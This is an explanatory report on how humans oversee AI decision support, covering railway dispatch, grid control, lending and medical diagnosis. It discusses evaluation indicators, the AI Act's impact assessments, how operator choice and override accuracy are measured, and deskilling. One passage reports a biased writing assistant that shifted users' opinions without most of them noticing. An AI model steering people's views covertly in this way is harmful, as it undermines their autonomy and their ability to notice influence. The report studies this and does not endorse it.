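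Dispatchers who have enough time to reject a bad plan may still accept it, so the team also needs to measure the share of wrong plans that dispatchers follow. Testers can insert a plan that uses a closed platform and count how many dispatchers accept it.

Suppose the team sets the limit at 10%, so that dispatchers may follow at most one in ten wrong plans. If a dispatcher receives 50 plans per shift and 4% are wrong, a dispatcher at the limit follows an average of 0.2 wrong plans per shift. In a control centre with 20 desks and three shifts a day, dispatchers would then follow 12 wrong plans every day. This might be tolerable if each one causes a few minutes' delay, but not if some leave trains stuck in a tunnel. It makes more sense to decide how much harm the railway can accept and calculate each dispatcher's limit from that than to choose 10% because it sounds strict.

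### The 62 indicators

AI4REALNET has its own 62 key performance indicators and 12 scenarios for assessing how reliable, adaptable and efficient the AI systems are. They are in Deliverable D4.1, according to a report on the project's work up to September 2025 from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. *Evaluation and test protocols*, a short public summary of the deliverable, adds that the evaluation consists of two validation campaigns.

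In the technical part of the evaluation, software agents imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures in simulated networks, and researchers measure how well the systems recover. Other measures cover people's trust, workload and experience of using the system. The CORDIS report also mentions metrics for autonomy, how humans and AI learn from each other, and long-term impacts.

CORDIS's official description of the deliverable lists three areas of measurement: technical performance and scalability, robustness and safety, and the best balance between AI and human. The report does not name accountability or fairness as an area. These descriptions do not list the individual indicators, so some of the 62 may still relate to accountability or fairness. In the conceptual framework, Leyli-abadi and colleagues do call for traceable and auditable AI, and for a regulatory officer to check decisions against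 trustworthiness indicators.

Fairness still matters in dispatching, because dispatchers decide who arrives late. A lack of fairness measures would be understandable, though, since dispatchers do not approve or refuse anyone and the selection-rate ratio therefore does not fit their work.

### Criteria for societal impact

Suppose a dispatcher must either hold a regional train with 60 passengers for 12 minutes or hold an intercity train with 500 passengers for 3 minutes. Holding the regional train causes 720 passenger-minutes of delay and holding the intercity causes 1,500, so an assistant that minimises total passenger delay will recommend holding the regional train. If the same conflict occurs every weekday, all of the delay falls on the regional passengers, who each lose an hour a week.

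The railway could add a criterion, for example that no line's average delay from rescheduling may exceed twice the network average over a month. Each time the dispatcher holds the intercity train to stay within that limit, total passenger delay rises by 780 minutes. Engineers can calculate this increase, but somebody with authority over the timetable has to decide whether the fairer distribution justifies it.

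ALTAI's sixth heading covers this kind of effect on society, as well as effects on work and skills. For the dispatchers, a criterion might be that each completes two simulated disruptions a month without the assistant, in no more time than they took before the railway introduced it. Because the heading is about society and the environment, it does not cover the well-being of individual users, which is how one of the applications that Bayerl and colleagues examined treated human well-being.

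The High-Level Expert Group recommended that organisations carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using ALTAI. Its sample questions cover discrimination, children's rights, data protection, and the freedoms of expression and assembly. The AI Act has since made such an assessment compulsory for some deployers. As adopted in 2024, Article 27 applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The Digital Omnibus postponed the starting date of the chapter that contains this article.

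The bank that refused the courier would therefore have to carry out an assessment before first using its scoring system. The assessment must describe:

- how the bank will use the system, and for how long and how often;
- which kinds of people it is likely to affect;
- which specific harms they could suffer;
- how human oversight will work;
- what the bank will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain.

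The bank must also report the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. For the courier, a useful assessment would identify self-employed applicants as a group the model may assess inaccurately and explain how they can challenge a refusal.

Article 27 mostly leaves out the settings that AI4REALNET studies. It exempts critical infrastructure uses such as electricity supply, and Annex III lists road traffic as a high-risk infrastructure use but not railways or air traffic. A railway operator that wants to know how its assistant distributes delay may therefore have to investigate on its own initiative.

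The assessment that Article 27 requires is descriptive and has no numerical pass mark. De Santis and Esposito (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, try to connect it to measurable indicators. They combine it with ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard for AI impact assessment, because the standard adds procedures for documentation and continued monitoring. They break the legal and procedural obligations into parts, choose metrics for each, and bring the resulting evidence together. They tried this method on a clinical decision support system under simulated stress conditions.

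They also list example metrics for the AI Act's requirements. For human oversight, these include how often a human is in the loop, how long it takes to intervene, and whether an override is available. For accountability, the metrics include how much of the system's activity the logs cover and how long the organisation keeps them.

These metrics are easy to collect, but a bank could score well on all of them even if its loan officer just clicks through 200 recommendations a day.

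De Santis and Esposito list three fairness metrics side by side, namely equal selection rates, the ratio between those rates, and equal error rates. A bank generally cannot satisfy all of these at once, as the example of the 200 loan applicants showed, so it still has to choose among them.

Some rights are not suited to metrics. De Santis and Esposito's template for the assessment includes human dignity and access to justice, with a yes-or-no box and space to describe the impact, but their example metrics for the AI Act cover neither. A written explanation of how the courier could challenge the refusal would be more useful there than a score.

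### How well ALTAI works in practice

In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud (2026) tested whether people assessing the same system would reach similar results. The system recommended products on a Norwegian second-hand goods website. The researchers, who specialise in different fields, first practised on the questions about human agency and compared their interpretations. Each then completed ALTAI independently, and two senior employees of the company completed it together.

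The four assessments still differed widely. One researcher scored the system zero on transparency, the other two scored it about 3, and the company scored it about 4. The company had bought the recommender from a supplier, and its own senior staff could not answer several questions about how it worked. Tokas and colleagues conclude that the scores are not objective measurements and are better used to start a discussion about why people disagree.

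The researchers assessed only one product, and they deliberately worked without the supplier's internal documents because companies that buy AI often lack them. With better information, the scores might have been closer. But ALTAI also requires technical, legal, organisational and domain knowledge that one person is unlikely to have. In a control room, a dispatcher knows how long it takes to compare two plans, and a machine-learning engineer knows how old the input data is. Neither can judge the assistant alone, and averaging their scores would hide what each knows. A team could instead give each question to the person best able to answer it and record how certain they are.

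ALTAI also gives little help when requirements conflict. For example, asking dispatchers to record a reason for every override supports accountability by giving investigators a better record, but it can hinder human agency because it takes time during a disruption and may discourage overrides. Tokas and colleagues found no support in the tool for weighing such requirements against each other. They also could not trace its recommendations back to the answers that produced them, so it was hard to tell which recommendations mattered most.

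*E-LENS* (2025), a paper on checking AI systems against users' ethical requirements, repeats two further criticisms of ALTAI, that it lacks recommendations companies can act on and that it does not account for how experienced an organisation is in AI ethics. The recommendations in the Norwegian test were general. One was to take measures to consider the system's impact on privacy, which left the company to work out the measures itself.

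ALTAI is meant for AI systems in general, so it has nothing specific to control rooms. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say it needs to be specialised further for critical systems. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector* (2024) attempts this for energy with E-TAI, a framework built around ALTAI that advises users to treat most AI systems for smart grids as high-risk. The work is at an early stage even where operators already use AI. When Leyli-abadi and colleagues applied their own framework to GridOptions, a tool that suggests ways to relieve congested power lines in a working control room, a comprehensive risk assessment was still to come.

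The Norwegian test nevertheless gives some reason to use ALTAI in control rooms. Tokas and colleagues judge that it works best for clearly bounded systems that are important enough for questions about safety and oversight to be relevant, provided that the organisation built the system itself or the supplier is fully open about it. Such questions are less relevant to an online shop, which has little use for a stop button. A dispatcher's assistant fits the description much better, as long as the railway makes access to the supplier's documents a condition of purchase.

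### What indicators leave out

An indicator is a proxy for something broader and may not track it reliably. AI4REALNET's Human Assessment Module estimates an operator's cognitive performance and stress from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, so that the system can adjust how much it does by itself without interrupting the operator with questions. High stress could be a useful warning that a dispatcher has too much to do, but low stress is harder to interpret because a dispatcher who accepts every plan without reading it may be calm. The module also gives dispatchers less control over their own role, and some may not want their employer to monitor their hearts.

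Sorting indicators under headings can also hide connections between them. Bayerl and colleagues found that practitioners placed accuracy under human oversight in one case and under avoiding harm in another. Auditability appeared under three principles. They call a tidy principle-based framework "an illusion". A team that files accuracy only under technical robustness may improve it without checking what happens to the dispatchers' skills.

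The people who choose the indicators influence what gets measured. One of the groups that worked with Bayerl and colleagues observed that data scientists tend to favour technical solutions, while lawyers favour governance. Across the six applications, the participants devised 101 technical measures and 74 organisational ones, but every measure for human oversight was technical. Only one of the applications treated human oversight as a principle in its own right, so this is weak evidence about AI projects in general. The gap is still striking because effective oversight also depends on staffing, training and authority. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework that draws on the same work, has a separate category for measures that are both technical and organisational, such as a safety policy and the software controls that enforce it.

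People may also change their behaviour to meet a target. If a railway treats an override rate below 5% as a sign of over-reliance and questions dispatchers who fall below it, they can reach 5% by rejecting plans on quiet evenings, when it makes little difference, and still accept every plan during a major disruption. This would raise the override rate without reducing the over-reliance it was meant to detect.

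*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), which treats trust in AI as a moral relationship, argues that developers should define success criteria together with stakeholders. For the assistant, the team would involve dispatchers and passengers before settling on three minutes or on a limit for each line's delay. Dispatchers might point out that three minutes is plenty on an ordinary afternoon but too short in heavy snow, when they have to phone a station to find out which platforms are clear.

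## Deciding how much choice to leave the operator

A dispatcher who has three minutes to think may still have very little to decide if the screen shows one plan and a button to accept it. Designers settle this when they choose the form of the advice. Six forms are common, and they run roughly from least to most restrictive:

- Information only. The screen shows that two trains will need the same track at 14:20, and the dispatcher works out what to do. This is usually the slowest form, and the result is only as good as the dispatcher, but the judgment is the dispatcher's own.
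- Several options with their pros and cons. Comparing them takes time. In return, operators may see a plan they would not have thought of, and they still decide which drawbacks to accept.
- One recommendation, with every other action still open. The loan officer's screen works this way. It saves time, and it improves accuracy if the officer can tell good advice from bad. The officer keeps every formal choice but starts from the system's answer.
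- A reduced menu. The system blocks the actions it classes as unsafe. This prevents some mistakes, but it also blocks the right action whenever the system misclassifies it.
- Approve or reject. Decisions are fast and about as accurate as the system, because rejecting a proposal often leaves the operator with nothing better to put in its place.
- Intervention by exception. The system acts unless somebody stops it. Nothing waits for a person, so this is the fastest form, but operators affect only the cases they notice.

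Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, uses the last form for control energy, the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance. Its AI tool works out how much the grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them automatically, while operators keep an overview. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that if functions like this fail, people must be able to take over at the finest level of control.

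How much choice an operator has depends on more than how the screen presents the system's advice. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted to them. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises get the label "overprescriber" and can lose their licence or even face prosecution. Although the screen shows a recommendation, in practice their choice is closer to approving or rejecting it, with a penalty for rejecting.

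### The drone experiment

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens as a system takes choices away. They recruited 280 people online and kept the data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. Towards the end of each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as strong wind, a broken camera or an obstacle. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

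One group could select any of the six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI greyed out some actions, leaving four, two or one available. In the first nine situations, only one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had experienced a crash before answering questions about responsibility.

The researchers measured accuracy by how often the participant saved the drone in the first nine situations, and timed each choice. To measure responsibility, they asked participants to rate their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

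Participants with a single action were more accurate and faster than every other group. This is expected, because in the first nine rounds they could crash only by rejecting the action or running out of time. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy or speed.

Felt responsibility followed the same pattern. Participants with one action felt less responsible for the final crash than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. The one-action group also felt that they had less causal influence on the crash and understood it less, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Faas and colleagues summarise ratings of the AI as unchanged too, although their detailed results show a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

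*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports further measures from the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Participants with one action felt less autonomous than every other group and found the work less meaningful than those with two or six. Both differences grew over the ten rounds, which involved only about ten minutes of interaction with the system. But having one action made the task less demanding than having four or six, and it had no significant effect on motivation.

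Among participants who had a choice, each extra point of perceived autonomy on a seven-point scale was associated with about five percentage points more accuracy. It is unclear which caused which, since saving a few drones could easily make someone feel in control.

Most participants were not drone pilots, no real drone was at risk, and every video ended in an emergency, whereas real supervision is mostly waiting. The responsibility result also concerns how responsible participants felt, and people can feel more or less responsible than they are.

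### Why the shorter menus did not help

When the researchers in this experiment decided which wrong actions to leave selectable, they used the ones that people had chosen most often in an earlier study. The AI therefore greyed out actions that few people would have picked anyway, so the experiment doesn't establish that cutting a menu from six actions to two is pointless for accuracy.

Offering fewer actions might also help beginners. The six-action group's accuracy started about 15 percentage points below the two-action group's and had nearly caught up by the ninth round.

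The bigger limitation is that the AI was perfect until the last round. A simple model shows why this matters. Let $a_k$ be the probability that a menu of $k$ actions contains the right one, and $c_k$ the probability that the operator picks it when it is there. Then

$$\text{joint accuracy} = a_k \times c_k$$

In the first nine rounds $a_k$ was 1 for every menu, so removing wrong actions carried no risk. With a fallible system, each cut may remove the right action. Some invented figures:

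| Selectable actions | Menu contains the right action | Operator then picks it | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Two | 85% | 75% | 64% |
| One | 55% | 100% | 55% |

The two-action menu does best here because the AI is good at narrowing the options but poor at choosing the best one. If its first choice were right 95% of the time, offering only that action would work much better. A design team therefore needs to know how often the right answer is among the system's top two or four, which the accuracy of its first choice does not show. The team could also add a button that restores the blocked actions, at least where the operator has more than seven seconds.

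Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove ineffective options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also recognize that if two options are enough to make people feel responsible, a designer could abuse this by adding a second option that does nothing useful. The "reject all" button in the experiment was close to such an option, since doing nothing could not save the drone. Participants used it in under 2% of decisions.

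### Several plans in a Dutch control room

GridOptions, the tool for relieving congested power lines, leaves operators much more choice. TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator, developed it for a part of its 110-kilovolt grid that has nine controllable substations. Operators can reroute power by changing how lines connect inside a substation. This costs far less than paying power plants to change their output, but there are too many possible combinations of connections for a person to examine.

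Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how the software finds its plans:

1. It calculates the load on every line for each permitted configuration and each time step of the next day, including what would happen if any one component failed.
2. It keeps configurations that stay within safe limits, preferring those that would work for many hours in a row.
3. It searches for day-long plans that do well on five objectives. Two concern line loads, with all components working and after a failure. The others favour simple plans with little switching. The software repeats the search with many different weightings of the five.
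4. It groups similar plans and keeps a few from each group, usually 20 to 30 in total.
5. It checks these with the more precise simulator that operators already use.

The operator sees a table with each plan's highest line load at each time step and the number of substations to change. One plan might remove every overload but require switching several times, while another might need only one change in the morning but leave one hour slightly over the limit. The operator decides which is better. According to Viebahn and colleagues, even fairly simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%.

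Twenty or thirty new plans every day turned out to be too many. The calculations took too long, and operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it on a real grid. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist, which it planned to update perhaps once a month after evaluating new plans with the operators.

So this generous design also ended up with a reduced list of plans, but the operators helped decide what went on it and could learn every plan in advance. The drone's AI, by contrast, removed actions as the operator was deciding and gave no reasons. However, a fixed list may not include the best plan for an unusual day.

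*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed a task, four operators needed no help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust was lower, at 69 out of 100. Three operators also rated usability at 92 and workload at zero, but the researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent results on the tasks.

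These scores show that operators can use the tool. The researchers did not compare it with another design, so the scores cannot show whether offering several plans leads to better decisions than offering one. Viebahn and colleagues also acknowledge that no test included a poor solution from the AI. Their view that showing the evidence for and against several options reduces over-reliance is plausible but untested here.

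The operators also had more time than drone pilots do. They do this analysis the evening before, so they can spend several minutes on a table. A dispatcher with three minutes might be able to consider only two or three plans.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues also point out that GridOptions helps operators decide but does not directly support their learning or motivation. They suggest letting operators enter their own plan and compare it with the recommended ones. This would extend operators' choice beyond the system's menu and give them a reason to keep coming up with ideas.

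### How skill changes over months

Support can also change what an operator is capable of deciding. Buijsman and colleagues describe a risk to domain-specific autonomy, the ability to govern one's own actions within a particular area of skill. It requires the competence to make informed judgments in that area and values about it that are really one's own. A loan officer could lose this autonomy at work but keep it elsewhere.

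People's competence can decline because they forget what they no longer use and lose confidence in the judgments they make unaided. The loss of confidence matters for overrides, because an officer who can still read a file well but no longer trusts that reading will probably follow the score.

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics then used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

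Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

To get a sense of the size, compare this with the benefit of AI while it is on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that put the gain at 8.1 percentage points. If both figures held everywhere, and a clinic used AI in a share $s$ of its examinations, the overall change in detection would be

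$$8.1s - 6.0(1-s)$$

This is positive only when $s$ is above about 0.43. A clinic that used the AI for a third of its patients would find adenomas in fewer patients than before it bought the system.

The Polish result may not hold everywhere. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and other trends over time as remaining explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also advised caution about concluding that AI alone was the cause. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

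A later trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
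|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level, so the doctors had not lost skill or clearly gained any. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes that group's result less certain. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also finds some reassurance in a separate study by Okumura and colleagues.

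The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because a modest decline in detection after the AI period would fit both. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after that period were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89). The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

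A deployer can check this with its own staff by recording how they perform when the system is off. But it also needs figures from before it introduced the system, which it cannot collect later.

### Borrowed values

AI help can shift an operator's values as well as their skills. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI. They made more errors than people without help, even in a second round after the AI was removed. In another experiment, by Jakesch and colleagues, participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one side. Both their texts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards the side it favoured. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it contradicted it.

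A bank's model trained on old lending decisions might give lower scores to applicants with irregular income. A loan officer who sees thousands of these scores could come to regard self-employed people as irresponsible. The officer would then refuse a self-employed courier even when the software was down, and the refusal would look like an independent judgment.

Buijsman and colleagues argue that such a shift undermines autonomy because people can endorse or reject a change in their values only if they notice it. Colleagues can also influence an employee's attitudes without the employee noticing, but they disagree with one another, while a single model pushes every officer in the bank in the same direction. The evidence is still limited because both experiments tested people shortly after they used the AI, and neither involved years of professional work.

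As a remedy, the same paper proposes "positive friction", meaning small interruptions that make people reflect, and systems that adapt to the user's values. The second is risky for lending, because a system that adapted to an officer who preferred applicants from backgrounds like their own would reinforce that preference.

### Designing the operator's job

The operator's job depends on more than how much choice the screen offers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology to check an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline cases, or to work out where the AI was weak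 and look there.

The participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other people doing the same work. Faas and colleagues connect these wishes to SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, is relational (involves other people), and makes tolerable demands. Sterz and colleagues list motivation to do the job properly as a condition of effective oversight, so dull work is also a safety problem.

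People who have too little control over a decision sometimes find indirect ways to influence it. Faas and colleagues cite a case study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers whose main task was to enter data into an AI system and pass its decision on to the applicant. Some started manipulating the data to change the result. The scores were then unreliable, the officers' overrides were hidden, and anyone who later examined the file would have found false information in it.

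One way to avoid this is to give people and AI separate tasks where possible. Buijsman and colleagues recommend this because correcting a mostly reliable system is tedious and gives little practice. They cite a Swedish study of breast cancer screening by Dembrower and colleagues. Two radiologists usually read each scan, but in the study one radiologist and an AI read it independently, and a patient went on to further tests if either raised a concern. This saved work and found more cancers, and the radiologist still read every scan in full.

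The bank could let the system handle clearly good applications and give the loan officer complete authority over the unclear ones. It could later show the officer which of those borrowers repaid their loans. This work would be more interesting and better practice, but also more tiring. Since every case would be hard, ten minutes per application might no longer be enough. Where tasks cannot be separated, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without the system, as pilots already have.

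### If the system decides better

One objection to preserving choice is that if the system makes better decisions than the operator, every choice left to the operator risks a worse outcome, such as a crashed drone or a missed adenoma. On this view, autonomy is only a means to good decisions, and there is no reason to protect it once it stops producing them.

The objection has some support. In the drone experiment, accuracy rose only when participants had no real choice, and Faas and colleagues themselves ask whether oversight should be mandatory in such cases. Buijsman and colleagues accept that some losses of autonomy are harmless; few people mind, for example, that calculators have weakened their mental arithmetic.

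But calculators are far more reliable than AI systems, and their serious failures are easier to spot. An AI system can also be more accurate than a person on average but less accurate on a particular kind of case. Suppose the scoring model is right for 96% of salaried applicants and 80% of self-employed ones, while the officer is right for 90% and 88%. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, the model alone is right 94.4% of the time and the officer alone 89.8%. If the officer decides only the self-employed cases, the bank is right 95.2% of the time. The officer is less accurate overall but still improves the result, provided that the bank knows which cases to hand over.

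Judging which plan is better also requires a standard. There may not be a GridOptions plan that is best on all five objectives, so somebody must decide how much extra switching a lower load is worth. If the software returned only one plan, an engineer would have made that decision months earlier. This is a strong argument for human choice, though not always for the operator's, since managers could set the rule openly and leave operators to apply it.

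The operator's own interest in meaningful work also matters, but less. It can justify a slower or more expensive process, but not missing cancers that a machine would have found.

The objection succeeds for some tasks. If an operator has only seven seconds to decide, success is easy to define, and the system has proved very reliable in the same conditions, leaving the decision to a person will mostly add errors. The bank or drone company should automate the decision and have people supervise the system as a whole, with the power to withdraw it. An operator kept at the screen with a single button to press would delay the decision and could be blamed for it, without adding any judgment.

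## Helping operators notice when the system is wrong

An operator with a real choice improves decisions only by using it in the right cases. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can change what the system does or what happens as a result. An admissions officer who reports unfair rankings lacks this power if nobody acts on the reports.
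- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it. A judge who sees a high reoffending score before reading the file may mostly notice the facts that fit the score.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles for hours while nothing happens cannot help losing concentration.
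- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risks. A racist overseeing university admissions could deliberately override high rankings for people of colour.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a similar list of conditions for medical AI, with time to assess the output as a separate condition.

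These conditions describe one person. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add the organisation around that person. They separate the task, such as diagnosing a scan with AI, from its oversight, which can happen at three levels. A radiologist corrects a single report in real time. A clinical safety officer checks results over weeks to see whether the system is getting worse. A compliance officer enforces the law and the contract. When they applied their framework to hiring, writing down everyone's role showed them that neither of two overseers might end up responsible.

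They also divide the problem of knowledge into whether information is available, whether the person detects it, and whether the person interprets it correctly. Suppose an old debt has distorted the courier's credit score. The debt's date may be on a screen that the loan officer cannot open, or in small grey type that the officer overlooks. Or the officer may see the date and mistake it for the date of the last missed payment. Training could prevent that mistake, but it would not give the officer access to the screen.

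Gaube and colleagues list three increasingly demanding goals for oversight: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and "synergy", where the person and the system do better together than either would alone.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. An operator corrects 30 of its 100 errors but also overturns 45 of its 900 right answers, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. This happens even though the operator corrects 30% of the errors and overturns only 5% of the right answers, because there are nine times as many right answers as errors.

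Let $p$ be the system's accuracy, $c$ the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and $s$ the share of its right answers that the operator overturns. Then

$$\text{joint accuracy} = p(1-s) + (1-p)c$$

The operator improves on the system only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers, so $(1-p)c$ must be greater than $ps$. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{c}{s} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The operator in the example has a ratio of 6 (30 to 5). The table shows how the same operator would do with better and worse systems.

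| System's accuracy | Ratio needed to break even | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 82.0% |
| 90% | 9 | 88.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 91.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.4% |

This operator improves results with the 80% system but worsens them with the others. With the 99% system, even an operator who caught every error would make the results worse if they also overturned more than about 1% of the right answers. Operators therefore need stronger evidence to override a more accurate system. A signed contract guaranteeing the courier two years of work might be strong enough, but a good feeling about the application would not.

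The condition treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing an error does 20 times as much harm as overriding a correct answer, the required ratio at 99% accuracy falls from 99 to about 5, and the operator in the example does more good than harm. This could apply to a doctor who overrides the system only when it says "clear", to order a second scan, but not to one who also overrides "suspicious" to send patients home.

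The required ratio also depends on the kind of case. If the credit model is right only 80% of the time for self-employed applicants, the ratio for them is 4, even if the model is right 99% of the time overall.

The 30% catch rate in the example is realistic for some work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. Broader evidence also suggests that synergy is rare. *Humanwashing* (2026) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination brought gains where the AI did not outperform people, which is consistent with the arithmetic.

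People may be more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its recommendations, so organisations might keep a person involved to encourage its use. In a 2021 experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Participants chose whether to get a recommendation from an algorithm or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Those who had to accept the recommendation unchanged chose the algorithm 66% of the time. The share was seven percentage points higher among those who could adjust it.

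But the adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles for people who could adjust the recommendation and 17.4 for those who could not. Participants changed 64% of the better recommendations but only 60% of the worst quarter, and their changes to the worst ones were smaller.

The loss of accuracy was small, and these participants had little to contribute because they had no expertise in American schools, no information that the algorithm lacked, and no feedback on their predictions. Still, the participants who could adjust recommendations were also more confident in their predictions, which is a warning to any organisation that measures oversight by how comfortable people are with it.

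### Doctors with a failing AI

Operators may still be worth keeping as a safety net in case a good system breaks down. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

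Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half first made their own classification, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected that classifying first would help physicians override wrong advice.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block, where the AI was right 90% of the time, to 58.33% in the last, where it was always wrong. In the first block, they must have ended up rejecting at least 9% of the AI's correct recommendations, and more if they caught any of its errors. In the last block, there were only two possible answers, so they rejected 58.33% of the wrong recommendations.

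In the last block, the physicians who judged first were right 52.08% of the time and the others 64.58%. Each group had only 24 people and each block only ten recordings, so this is weak evidence that judging first reduces accuracy, but nothing in the trial suggests that it helped.

The group that judged first also gave a measure of physicians' accuracy without the AI. Their unaided accuracy did not decline, and in the last three blocks it was higher than the accuracy of their final decisions. Some of them must therefore have judged the heart sounds correctly and then switched to a wrong answer.

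One possible reason is that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their first classifications fell from block to block, and faster than their trust in the AI, although those classifications were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% may have contributed. Only six of the 48 physicians reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, though 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

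Real failures may be subtler or come and go, whereas this AI collapsed within 40 cases, always in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sound and its picture as an extra clue, so it is unclear how much of that block's result comes from the bad advice alone. The physicians had no patient in front of them and little other clinical information, but they also had no other patients waiting.

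Experience probably reduces the problem but does not solve it. Experience made no difference in the trial, but *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

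It makes more sense for the hospital to look for this kind of failure than to expect each doctor to notice it. If the hospital compared 50 recommendations a week with confirmed diagnoses, it would expect about 5 errors from the AI at its best and about 20 once reliability had dropped to 60%. Somebody would have to confirm those 50 diagnoses, but the doctors could keep seeing patients. The weekly check would not help patients the AI had already misdiagnosed that week, so remedies for individual decisions still matter.

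### Explanations

In recent experiments, explanations have done little to help people catch errors, although they should help by letting operators check the reasons for a recommendation as well as its conclusion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed 69.9% of right advice without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without an explanation and 37.7% with one, not a significant difference. The explanations improved performance by making people more willing to accept good advice. Even with explanations, by the break-even condition, these participants would have been more accurate than the system alone only if it was right less than about 60% of the time.

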